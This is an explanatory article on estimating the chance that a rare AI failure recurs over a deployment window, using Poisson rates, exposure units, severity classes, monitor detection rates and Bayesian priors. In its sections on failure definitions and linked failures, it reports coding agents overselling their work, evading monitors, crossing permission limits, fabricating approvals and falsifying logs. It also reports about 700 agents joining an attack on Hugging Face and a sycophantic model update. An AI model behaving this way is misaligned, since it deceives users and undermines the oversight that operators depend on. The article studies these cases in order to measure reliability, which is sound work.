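# Estimating the chance that a rare AI failure happens again during a fixed period of use

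## Repeat failures, failure rates and deployment windows

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system fails and how long it is likely to run before it fails again. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the field began as a way for nineteenth-century insurers to calculate profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. Operators of AI systems now need the same kind of estimate. For example, an operator whose system has had one serious failure in six months of service may have to estimate the chance of a repeat in the next six months.

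A standard formula puts the chance of a repeat at 63%. How far that estimate can be trusted depends on how the operator defines a repeat and on four assumptions about the system.

### What counts as "again"

"Will it happen again?" can refer to the same fault, the same kind of failure from any cause, or any failure of equal severity. The probabilities can differ by a factor of ten or more, and people in the same meeting may well have different questions in mind.

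*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) provides a definition of a repeat of the same fault, written for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. An incident is a "variant" of a known one if it has the same causative factors, produces similar harms and involves the same systems. The database needed the term because editors cannot investigate each case from scratch if, for example, one face-recognition system misidentifies people every day. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) keeps the term but requires only "similar causes", so its definition also includes failures that repairing the original fault would not prevent.

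After a single event, the driverless-taxi company Cruise had to estimate how often the same fault would recur. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misread the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the person forward. After about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise concluded in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that, with that collision-detection software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The figure covers one fault in one subsystem, not the other ways the car could hurt someone.

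The same kind of failure can happen again after the original fault is gone. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car unit, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses that were flashing red lights. On November 9, 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of the vehicles. Most of the violations came after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The regulator is still looking for the causes of the later violations. If the old fault survived the update, the fix failed. If the update removed it and the cars were passing buses for some other reason, the same-fault rate may have dropped to zero while the same-kind rate barely changed.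 Engineers need to know which of these happened to write the next fix, although the danger to children is the same either way.

Incident descriptions often don't distinguish repeated accidents from repeated faults. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents that involved the same driverless vehicle and similar harms, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. These count as a repeated collision but as first occurrences of two different faults.

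Equal severity is the broadest of these meanings, since it groups failures that have only their severity in common. It is the one that matters to whoever must pay for the harm or decide whether to keep the system running.

### Exposure, rate and hazard

Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest measuring it in miles, task-hours or tool calls (occasions when an AI agent operates another piece of software). The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The deployment window, W, is the fixed amount of future use, in the same units, over which the operator wants to estimate the chance of another failure.

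Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of use, such as miles driven, as well as a count of failures. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) on California's public roads, and Zoox reported 58. Pan and colleagues put the rates at 0.083 per thousand miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, so Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements but about a seventh of the rate. For AI agents, the amount of use is usually missing from the data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events and found realized harm in 81 of the 336 in which a generative system itself acted. That 24% is a share of disclosed incidents, and estimating the chance that an agent's next run does harm would also require the number of runs.

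The hazard is the chance of failure in the next small unit of exposure, given that none has occurred so far. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds at one instant and may be different at the next. NIST keeps "hazard" and "failure rate" for items that fail once and leave service, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that return to service after a repair, as most AI systems do. If the rate is constant and failures are independent, the two quantities are equal, so λ can stand for both.

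A Poisson process models failures that occur independently of one another. It is homogeneous if the failure rate is constant and non-homogeneous if the rate varies. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) lists both among the common models for recurring failures and says the non-homogeneous version has become particularly popular. The homogeneous version is the better one to learn first because its calculation fits on one line.

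### The chance of at least one failure in a window

Cut the window W into n small steps, each holding W/n of exposure. The chance of a failure in any one step is close to λW/n, so the chance of getting through that step is 1 − λW/n. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the product, (1 − λW/n)^n. As the steps shrink and n grows, the product approaches exp(−λW). The repeat probability is whatever remains:

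P(at least one failure in W) = 1 − exp(−λW)

The operator's simplest guess at the rate is one failure per six months, and the window is six months, so λW = 1. With six monthly steps, the product gives a repeat probability of 66.5%. With 182 daily steps it gives 63.3%, and as the steps get shorter still it approaches 63.2%.

The expected number of failures in the window is λW. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it is close to the probability of at least one failure.

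| Expected failures, λW | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% |

The chance of a repeat failure, 1 − exp(−λW), expands to λW − (λW)²/2 plus smaller terms. Using λW alone always overstates the chance, by about 5% of its value when λW is 0.1 and about 0.5% when λW is 0.01.

The chance of a repeat failure depends on how many miles are driven. At Cruise's estimated rate of one failure per 10 million to 100 million miles, the chance is between 1% and 9.5% over 1 million miles. Over 20 million miles it is between 18% and 86%, a range too wide to help much with planning.

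The formula also works for all three meanings of "again", because the rates of independent failures add. Suppose an operator expects 0.1 failures from the original fault in the coming window, 0.2 of the same kind from other causes, and 0.4 unrelated failures, all equally severe. The chance of a repeat in that window is then 9.5% if "again" means the same fault, 26% if it means the same kind of failure, and 50% if it means any failure of equal severity.

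If the failure rate λ is constant, the time since the last failure doesn't affect the chance of another. A system that fails every six months on average is as likely to fail in the week after a failure as in a week that follows five months without one. The average exposure between failures is 1/λ, and the chance of running that long without a failure is about 37%.

### Moving a probability from one window to another

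Operators often hold a probability for one period and need it for another. Suppose the chance of failure in a window W1 is p. The chance of getting through W1 is 1 − p, which under a constant hazard equals exp(−λW1). Raising that to the power W2/W1 gives the chance of getting through W2, so the converted probability is:

1 − (1 − p)^(W2/W1)

A 2% chance of failure per month becomes 1 − 0.98^12, or 21.5%, over a year. Multiplying 2% by twelve gives 24%, which is a tolerable approximation. Over five years, the formula gives 70%, but multiplication gives 120%, which is impossible for a probability.

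One public scoring system gives the chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within 30 days. Scaling a score of 0.9 in proportion to a year would give about 11, but a probability can't exceed 1. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) avoid this by first converting the probability p over a period of length t into a rate, λ = −ln(1 − p)/t. They then calculate the probability over a period of any length W as 1 − exp(−λW), which is algebraically the same as 1 − (1 − p)^(W/t).

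The windows in these formulas are amounts of exposure, such as numbers of queries, so they can be measured in calendar time only while usage is steady. If a month with 10 million queries has a 2% chance of a repeat, a month with 30 million counts as three of those months and has a 5.9% chance.

### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation is exact if the operator knows the rate, the rate is constant, failures are independent and the system does not change. An operator of an AI system can rarely be sure that all four conditions hold.

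One failure in six months is compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower, so a careful estimate has to average over the possible rates. Running more systems without incident improves the estimate less than one might hope. NIST points out that precision depends mainly on the number of failures observed, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

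A constant rate means that every million queries has the same chance of failure. That becomes doubtful when a large customer brings new tasks or attackers start targeting the system. Wrongly assuming a constant rate can cause a large error. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a declining hazard to 1,362 software flaws, using the delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. If an AI system's hazard fell with age in the same way, a 2% chance of failure in the first month would grow to about 9% over the first year, compared with 21.5% under a constant hazard.

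Failures are not independent when they share a trigger. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and a prompt that defeats one copy of a model will often defeat the others. Shaffer and Voicu give a similar example of fifteen flaws in one web framework, each with a 2% chance of being exploited. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26%. If either all of them are exploited or none are, it is about 2%. The same calculation would apply to fifteen copies of one agent. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but failures with a shared trigger happen together, so the formula for independent failures overstates the chance of any failure and badly understates the chance of many at once.

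Operators deliberately break the last assumption every time they ship an update. Ezell and colleagues give two examples from 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could not immediately explain why, but changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined badly. In May, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) led the chatbot to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated exchanges. A failure rate measured in March would not have helped predict either episode. A repair also changes the system, though the operator hopes it will lower the failure rate. Pan and colleagues give the general rule that evidence about reliability stops being valid when the model, its tools or the documents it retrieves from change.

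### Why engineers start from a constant hazard

A constant hazard can be wrong in many ways, but it is a reasonable starting point, mainly because it has only one unknown. An operator who has seen one failure doesn't have enough data to estimate two unknowns. The model is also easy to extend. NIST recommends approximating a changing rate with a series of constant rates, one for each month or week, much as short straight lines can approximate a curve.

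A constant failure rate can also have a physical explanation. Cosmic-ray particles arrive at a constant average rate, so the failures they trigger do too. Similarly, an AI model may have a fixed weakness that only a rare input exposes. If such inputs arrive at random in a large and steady stream of use, failures will occur at a constant average rate per query, even though the weakness itself is not random.

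In other industries, engineers who plotted failure rates against age for many mechanical and electronic products repeatedly found a pattern called the bathtub curve. The failure rate starts high and falls quickly as early defects come to light, over several weeks to a few months according to NIST. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and finally rises as materials wear out. A constant hazard describes the level period. The bathtub curve is common but not universal, and a single failure isn't enough to tell where on it a system is.

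Software shows the early fall in failure rate that begins the bathtub curve. Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a help page from a statistics-software company, gives program errors as an example of failures that are more likely near a release and then become rarer. The later rise in the curve needs another explanation, because code does not physically wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that the equivalent of wear for an AI system is a growing mismatch between the world and its training data. The model stays the same while its users, its inputs and the tools it depends on change.

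The post's example of a random, mid-life failure is the Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which it attributes to the system not being trained for jaywalking. If so, the weakness was present from the first mile, and only the timing of a pedestrian's crossing was random. This is another example of a fixed weakness meeting a rare input, and it supports a constant failure rate better than it supports an ageing effect. The post's overall mapping is an analogy based on well-known episodes, not measured rates.

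Its most useful suggestion is that an AI system goes through "multiple, sequential and partly overlapped" bathtub curves. Each new model, prompt or tool can bring new early failures. If those take weeks or months to subside, as they do in hardware, a system that changes every few weeks may spend little time on the flat part of the curve, which the formula is meant for. The operator with one failure in six months may then have evidence about four or five different versions, and only the latest will be running when the next window starts.

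## Deciding what counts as a failure and as exposure

The constant-rate formula needs a count of failures and an amount of use. To get either number, an operator must first decide what behaviour counts as a failure, how severe it has to be, and which operating conditions and system version the estimate covers. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, evidence and an operating envelope, which is the range of users, inputs, tools and attacks that the claim covers.

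For a coding agent, the failure might be "the agent deletes or overwrites a user's data without approval, and restoring it takes more than an hour". The envelope might be customer sessions in which the agent has write access and nobody is attacking it. The version would be a particular combination of model, system prompt and tools. The evidence is then the log of sessions that fit this description, which excludes sessions that ran on an earlier model.

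The definition of failure also has to cover awkward cases. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent cannot support its conclusion and asks a human for help, although a log of completed tasks would probably show a failure. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid.

It is best to write down what counts as a failure and as exposure before looking at the record, because an operator who defines the failure as exactly what went wrong last month guarantees a count of at least one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Waymo about school buses, shows how specific a definition can be. Its definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so or is just finishing, and passing a bus whenever its stop arm is out. NHTSA also asked which software version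 the car was running in each incident.

Which software versions are counted can change the estimate a great deal. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, one fault behind these failures first appeared in a software release of August 20, 2025. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July. The fault could not have occurred during those miles, so counting them as exposure would make it look much rarer than it was.

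### Wider definitions and severity classes

A wider definition of failure includes more cases, which makes the estimated rate more precise, but that rate may combine different kinds of failure.

Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the August fault. The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counted 19 illegal passings of district buses since the start of the school year, whatever the cause. In a later case, on January 12, 2026, a human remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, according to the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator. A rate that combines this case with the software fault is a poor guide to how many failures a software repair would prevent.

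The choice of severity class can matter much more than that. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from logs that developers made public. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent, and used a language model to find and classify these breakdowns.

| Failure definition | Episodes | Per 100 sessions |
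|---|---|---|
| Any breakdown the developer objected to | 16,118 | 78 |
| Damage to code, the project or outside systems | 1,372 | 6.7 |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | 11 | 0.05 |

If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 100 sessions is above 99% when any system damage counts as a failure, and about 5% when only hard-to-reverse damage does.

With so few severe cases, we could estimate their rate from the common failures, but only while the share that is severe stays at about one in 1,500. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of misalignment per user turn (one message from the developer) fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints grew as a share of the total. Most of the 11 severe cases involved agents crossing explicit limits on what they were allowed to do, so the severe rate could get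 worse even as the overall rate improves.

Severity is also hard to judge. In a sample of 100 episodes, the language model's severity labels matched the experts' agreed labels 64% of the time, and the two experts initially agreed 71% of the time. If the model wrongly put one in a thousand of the milder episodes into the hard-to-reverse class, it would create about 16 false cases, more than the 11 it put there in total, so someone should read every case in a class this rare.

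Another review, of 8,600 coding-agent transcripts, defined "severe" differently and found a much higher rate. Its language-model judges looked for two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production. In SWE-chat, the public part of the sample, the judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

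The 1.9% rate is about 35 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found, also using SWE-chat. The results are compatible because they measure different kinds of severity. An agent that fabricates an approval record has behaved flagrantly even if a colleague catches it and nothing breaks. The judges could also flag misconduct that the user never noticed, which Tang and colleagues' definition excludes. An operator who reports that "severe failures occur in 2% of sessions" should therefore say which kind of severity they mean.

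### Choosing the unit of exposure

A good unit of exposure is one that carries about the same chance of failure each time. Every common unit breaks this rule somewhere.

| Unit | Suits | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Collisions in ordinary driving | The danger exists only in certain places |
| Queries | Failures that depend on a single request | A few kinds of request carry most of the risk |
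| Sessions | Harm to a user's task or project | Sessions get longer |
| Tool calls | Unsafe individual actions | A new version splits the same work into more calls |
| Agent-hours | Unattended work on long tasks | A faster model does more in an hour |
| Relevant encounters | Failures that need a particular situation | Nobody logs the situation |

Miles are a bad unit for school-bus failures, because a car on an empty road at midnight has no school bus to pass. When NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. The company's safety chief later said that the system handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States, according to Education Week (2026). Suppose there are 4,000 encounters a week during term and none in the summer holidays, and that a car wrongly passes the bus in one encounter out of 2,000. There would then be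 two failures per week of term, on average.

Over ten weeks of holiday and ten weeks of term, the cars drive 40 million miles and have about 20 failures. That rate of 0.5 per million miles predicts 10 failures in the next ten weeks of term, while the rate per encounter correctly predicts 20. An operator who looked only at the holiday weeks would have 20 million miles without a failure and no evidence about school buses. Adding motorway routes would also lower the rate per mile without making any car better at stopping.

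NHTSA avoided this problem by asking how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. In a separate investigation, according to Waymo's response, it asked how often each vehicle had crossed a school zone and how often each had picked up or dropped off passengers in one.

The failures and the exposure must also come from the same place and period. Austin's schools reported 1.5 violations a week. Dividing that by Waymo's nationwide encounters would make the rate too low, because that total includes encounters in every other city where the cars drive.

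With coding agents, the unit of exposure can change which product looks safer. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 misalignment episodes per user turn when developers worked with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, which makes the editor agents 2.6 times worse per turn. But command-line sessions are longer, and the study's breakdown implies about 85 episodes per 100 editor sessions and 68 per 100 command-line sessions, a gap of only 25%. Hard-to-reverse damage was less common in editor sessions, at about 4 cases per 10,000, than in command-line sessions, at about 7 per 10,000. These rates come from five and six cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

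Tool calls have a similar weakness. The roughly 6,000 SWE-chat sessions contain more than 355,000 of them, or about 59 each. If a new version made twice as many calls to do the same work, and did the same harm per session, a dashboard that tracked harm per call would show the failure rate halved, even though users would be no safer.

Monitor evasion can occur only in sessions that have a review or monitoring process, and many of the 8,600 transcripts came from sessions without one. If a quarter of sessions had such a process, a rate of 1.9% over all sessions would be 7.6% over those with one. A company that requires review of every change should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

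An operator can test a unit of exposure by splitting the record, for example by customer or month, and checking whether the failure rate per unit is roughly the same in each part. With only a few failures, this test has little power, so the operator has to choose a unit based on how the failure happens. Logging several units from the start takes little effort and lets the operator choose among them later.

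### Counting linked failures

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI evaluator METR examined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An operator could count the attack as one failure or as about 700.

Suppose a company has one such incident in a year of steady use. The constant-rate formula gives a 0.3% chance of another event in the next day if the company counts the incident as one event, and 85% if it counts 700. The higher figure is far too high because the formula assumes that events are independent, and the 700 all belonged to one attack.

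A workable rule is to count failures as one event if one of them led to the others, or if the same outside trigger set them all off within a period the operator fixed in advance, such as 24 hours. The operator records the size of the event separately, as the number of agents, sessions or people involved. Under this rule, the July attack is one event of size 700.

Two failures can share a weakness and still be separate events. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an operator who merged failures on that basis might never count more than one. Waymo's school-bus failures in the autumn of 2025 often had the same underlying fault, but they involved different buses on different days, so they count separately.

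The event count is the number to use for estimating the chance of another attack. The number 700 is useful for estimating how likely an agent is to join an attack once one has begun, and the exposure is then the number of agents that had the chance to join. Size also matters for expected harm, which is the event rate times the average harm per event. With only one event on record, the average size is just the size of that event, and the next one could be much smaller or larger.

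One incident can also produce several reports. NHTSA told Waymo to count these separately, so a crash that led to a consumer complaint and a field report would appear in three categories. That makes sense for a regulator collecting documents, but anyone who added up the categories to count crashes would count that one three times.

Some links between cases are harder to classify. In the 8,600 transcripts, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. The rule above counts these cases separately because they came from different sessions, but they reflect one person's working setup more than the behavior of the AI across users in general. It is sensible to calculate the rate with and without that user and report both. Statistical models of clustering can handle such partial links, but they need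 more events than most operators have.

### Correcting for missed failures

An operator can count only the failures that somebody notices. If a monitor catches a fraction d of all failures and the true rate is λ, the recorded rate is dλ, so the operator has to divide the recorded rate by d to estimate λ.

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failures and has found three in a million sessions. The corrected rate is 3/0.6, or five per million. This correction raises the estimated chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000 sessions from 26% to 39%. If the share it catches could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the chance could be from 28% to 63%. This range does not include the uncertainty from estimating the rate from just three observed failures.

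False alarms, by contrast, inflate the failure count, so the operator should first multiply the number of alerts by the fraction that are real. Tang and colleagues had two experts check 200 of their episodes and estimated that 93% were genuine. When annotators checked 30 sessions for missed episodes, they gave an average completeness score of 1.77 out of 2. That check covers only breakdowns visible in the conversation, so it would miss a mistake by the agent that the developer fixed without mentioning it.

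Dividing a count of zero by d still gives zero, but incomplete monitoring weakens the evidence. A million sessions without an alert, under a monitor that catches 60% of failures, provide as much evidence as 600,000 under a perfect monitor.

The fraction d can be very low without anyone suspecting it. Austin's bus drivers had reported no problems with Waymo's cars, but the school district found 20 illegal passings when it reviewed video from the cameras on its buses' stop arms, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

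One way to measure d is to plant known failures among ordinary sessions and see how many the monitor catches. Realistic failures are hard to find. METR released *MALT* (2025), a labelled collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, because the lack of public examples made it hard to measure how accurate monitors are. The collection includes behaviour that researchers prompted, which may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises unprompted.

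Another way to estimate d is to compare two detection methods. If users report 20 failures and the monitor independently caught 12 of those, d is about 60%. If the monitor found 30 in all, the total is probably near 50. The estimate depends on the two methods being independent, but users and monitors both tend to notice conspicuous failures, which makes d look higher than it is.

An operator can also have people read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. This works well for common failures but hardly at all for rare ones. In the example above, the monitor misses two failures per million sessions, so reading 10,000 sessions would find 0.02 missed failures on average.

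d is therefore least certain for the rarest failures. If a monitor has caught all three known cases, d might still be as low as 37%, since a monitor that weak would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Planted tests can add more cases, but only of kinds that somebody has already thought of. Some severe failures also lower d, because an agent that disables a check or falsifies a log makes its own failure harder to find.

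### Why public incident counts are not rates

Public databases of AI incidents leave both the exposure and the detection fraction unknown. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three factors that a raw count combines: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each unit of use causes harm. The expected count is roughly the product of the three. If it doubles in a year, each unit of use may have become twice as likely to cause harm, people may have used the systems twice as much, or journalists may have reported twice the share of incidents.

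Driverless cars in California are a rare case where we can see how much this matters, because companies testing there must report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

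Abraham and colleagues then used each series separately to sort 85 months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two classifications achieve, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

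Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions of failure rather than from reporting. The state counts every collision, however minor, while the database collects events that made the news, including some outside California and some in Teslas under human supervision. The database is still a poor source of rates, because someone using it alone would not know how its definition differed from the one they needed.

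The most worrying mismatch was that California recorded at least one collision in every month for which the database had no driverless-car incidents. These made up 54% of the months compared, and Abraham and colleagues' method labelled them "no evidenced occurrence".

An operator can read the individual reports in incident databases to learn what kinds of failure to define and log. By reading such reports, Abraham and colleagues could identify when companies had expanded or withdrawn their fleets, which the statistical method had missed. The failure rate, however, has to come from the operator's own count of failures and exposure.

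## Estimating the chance of a repeat when the rate is constant

An operator who has decided what to count and recorded k failures over a past exposure E wants to know the chance of at least one more in a future window W. If the failure rate is constant, the operator can calculate a best guess at the rate, the range of rates compatible with the record, and a single probability of another failure that averages over the possible rates. These approaches give similar answers when the record contains many failures, but can differ widely when it contains one or none.

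A constant rate is easiest to defend for a finished product. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept it for the final version of a driverless car in conditions that do not change. They also suggest it could be used while engineers are still updating the car's learned components, if a simpler, unchanging safety system can stop the car whatever those components do. The safety system may then largely determine the overall failure rate. They call this only a first approximation, because an update also changes which failures the safety system has to catch. The same argument might apply to a coding agent whose destructive commands all pass through a fixed permission check.

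### The best guess and the exact interval

The best guess at the rate is k/E. Treating this as the true rate gives the plug-in answer, 1 − exp(−kW/E). For one failure in the past six months and a window covering the next six, the answer is the 63% from earlier.

The exact Poisson interval gives the range of rates compatible with the record. If the true rate is λ, the number of failures in E has a Poisson distribution with mean m = λE, and the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−m) m^k / k!. The lower limit of the 95% interval for m is the value at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. Dividing both limits by E turns them into rates.

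For k = 1, the lower limit solves 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.0253. The upper limit solves e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.025, which gives m = 5.57. The true rate could therefore be as low as about 1/40 of the best guess or as high as about 5.6 times the best guess. If the window is as long as the record, the chance of a repeat is between 2.5% and 99.6%.

| Failures, k | Lower limit of m | Upper limit of m | Chance of a repeat when W = E |
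|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | 2.5% to 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 | 21% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 | 46% to 99.98% |
| 5 | 1.62 | 11.67 | 80% to nearly 100% |

A second failure raises the lower limit almost tenfold but the upper limit by only 30%, so the first few failures mainly rule out the lowest rates. For other values of k, a spreadsheet can calculate the limits from the chi-squared distribution. The lower limit is half the distribution's 2.5% point with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half its 97.5% point with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom.

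Many textbooks use the shortcut k ± 1.96√k for the limits of m. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses it only when more than 30 failures are expected. With one failure, the shortcut gives a lower limit of −0.96, which is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative.

### Averaging over the possible rates

An interval from 2.5% to 99.6% accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is hard to act on. It also doesn't show that values near its ends are less plausible than values in the middle. A predictive probability is the average chance of a repeat over all possible rates, with each rate weighted by how plausible it is.

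The weights start from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the operator looked at the record. A convenient family of priors gives the rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1), where the operator chooses a.

1. The chance of seeing k failures in E is proportional to λ^k e^(−λE). Multiplying the prior by this gives the updated weight, λ^(k+a−1) e^(−λE), which is a gamma distribution.
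2. If the rate is λ, the chance of getting through the window without a failure is e^(−λW). Its weighted average is the integral of λ^(k+a−1) e^(−λ(E+W)) over all rates, divided by the integral of λ^(k+a−1) e^(−λE).
3. The integral of λ^(n−1) e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is Γ(n)/c^n, where Γ is the gamma function. With n = k + a, the top integral is Γ(k+a)/(E+W)^(k+a) and the bottom one is Γ(k+a)/E^(k+a).
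4. The gamma functions cancel, so the chance of no failure is (E/(E+W))^(k+a).

The chance of a repeat is therefore:

P(at least one failure in W) = 1 − (E/(E+W))^(k+a)

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives versions of this formula with a = 0 and a = 1 for forecasters who need a base rate for events such as pandemics and earthquakes.

When k = 1 and W = E, the fraction in the formula is 1/2, so the chance of a repeat is 50% for a = 0, 65% for a = 1/2 and 75% for a = 1.

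With a = 0, the average of the possible rates is exactly k/E, the rate behind the plug-in answer of 63%, but the chance of a repeat is only 50%. It is lower because the chance of a repeat can't go above 100%, so high rates raise the average chance less than low rates reduce it. For example, if the rate were equally likely to be zero or twice the best guess, the average rate would be unchanged, but the chance of a repeat would be halfway between 0% and 86%, or 43%.

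How much the choice of method matters depends on the window. These are the answers after one failure:

| Window | Plug-in | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of E | 9.5% | 9.1% | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| Same as E | 63.2% | 50.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| Ten times E | 99.995% | 90.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% |

The plug-in answer is reasonable for a short window, where the prior can change the result by a factor of about two. It is far too confident for a long window, because one failure is too little evidence to support such extreme odds. For a window of ten times E, the plug-in answer gives a 1 in 22,000 chance of no failure, while the predictive formula with a = 0 gives 1 in 11.

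### What each prior assumes

With a = 0, the prior gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight. Before seeing any data, a rate between 1 and 10 failures a year is as plausible as one between 10 and 100, or one between 0.1 and 1. Sevilla and Erdil derive this prior by requiring that it stay the same when the forecaster changes units, for example from failures per month to failures per query.

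With a = 1, every rate has the same weight. The band from 10 to 100 failures a year is ten times as wide as the band from 1 to 10, so it gets ten times the weight. This puts much more weight on high rates, although equal weighting may sound more neutral. The prior has the same effect on the formula as adding one imaginary failure to the record.

The middle value, a = 1/2, gives the Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate. It adds half an imaginary failure and gives each tenfold band of failure rates about three times the weight of the band below. The Jeffreys prior comes from a general rule that gives the same result whether one describes the system by its failure rate or by the average time between failures.

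People often use a = 1 without knowing it when they apply Laplace's rule of succession. After S occurrences in T trials, the rule puts the chance of an occurrence on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil point out that the answer depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which the predictive formula gives for k = 0, W = E and a = 1. An operator who counts agent runs as trials will be close to that limit.

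The prior matters less as failures accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile in the roughly seven and a half years before the start of 2030. Using the three most recent such earthquakes, they got 62% with a = 0 and 76% with Laplace's rule applied month by month. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, they got 56% with a = 0 and 60% with Laplace's rule applied year by year.

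Few operators will ever have 14 severe failures to work with. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the record holds few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior, and that people often choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy. All three values of a give priors of that kind. A sensible default is to report the answer for a = 1/2 alongside the other two, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the prior. An operator with evidence about the rate, from tests or from similar systems, should use that evidence instead.

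### Where the record starts and stops

Operators usually start asking about repeats because something has just failed. If an operator makes the estimate right after the first failure, E is the wait for that failure. When W = E, a repeat within W means that the next wait is shorter than the first. Under a constant rate, the two waits are independent and follow the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the shorter. The chance of a repeat is therefore 50% whatever the rate is, which matches the formula with a = 0. For larger k too, if many operators each stop their record at the kth failure, the formula with a = 0 will be right on average.

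A record that stops on a date fixed in advance, such as the end of a quarter, normally includes some failure-free time after the last failure. For these records, no single value of a is right on average for every possible rate, but a = 1/2 is a common compromise. The rule that produces the Jeffreys prior also gives a = 1/2 for these records, but it gives a = 0 for records that stop at a failure.

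The exact interval also depends on how the record ends. For one failure, the upper limit of m is 5.57 if the record stops on a preset date, but 3.69 if it stops at the failure. The upper limit on the chance of a repeat is 99.6% in the first case and 97.5% in the second.

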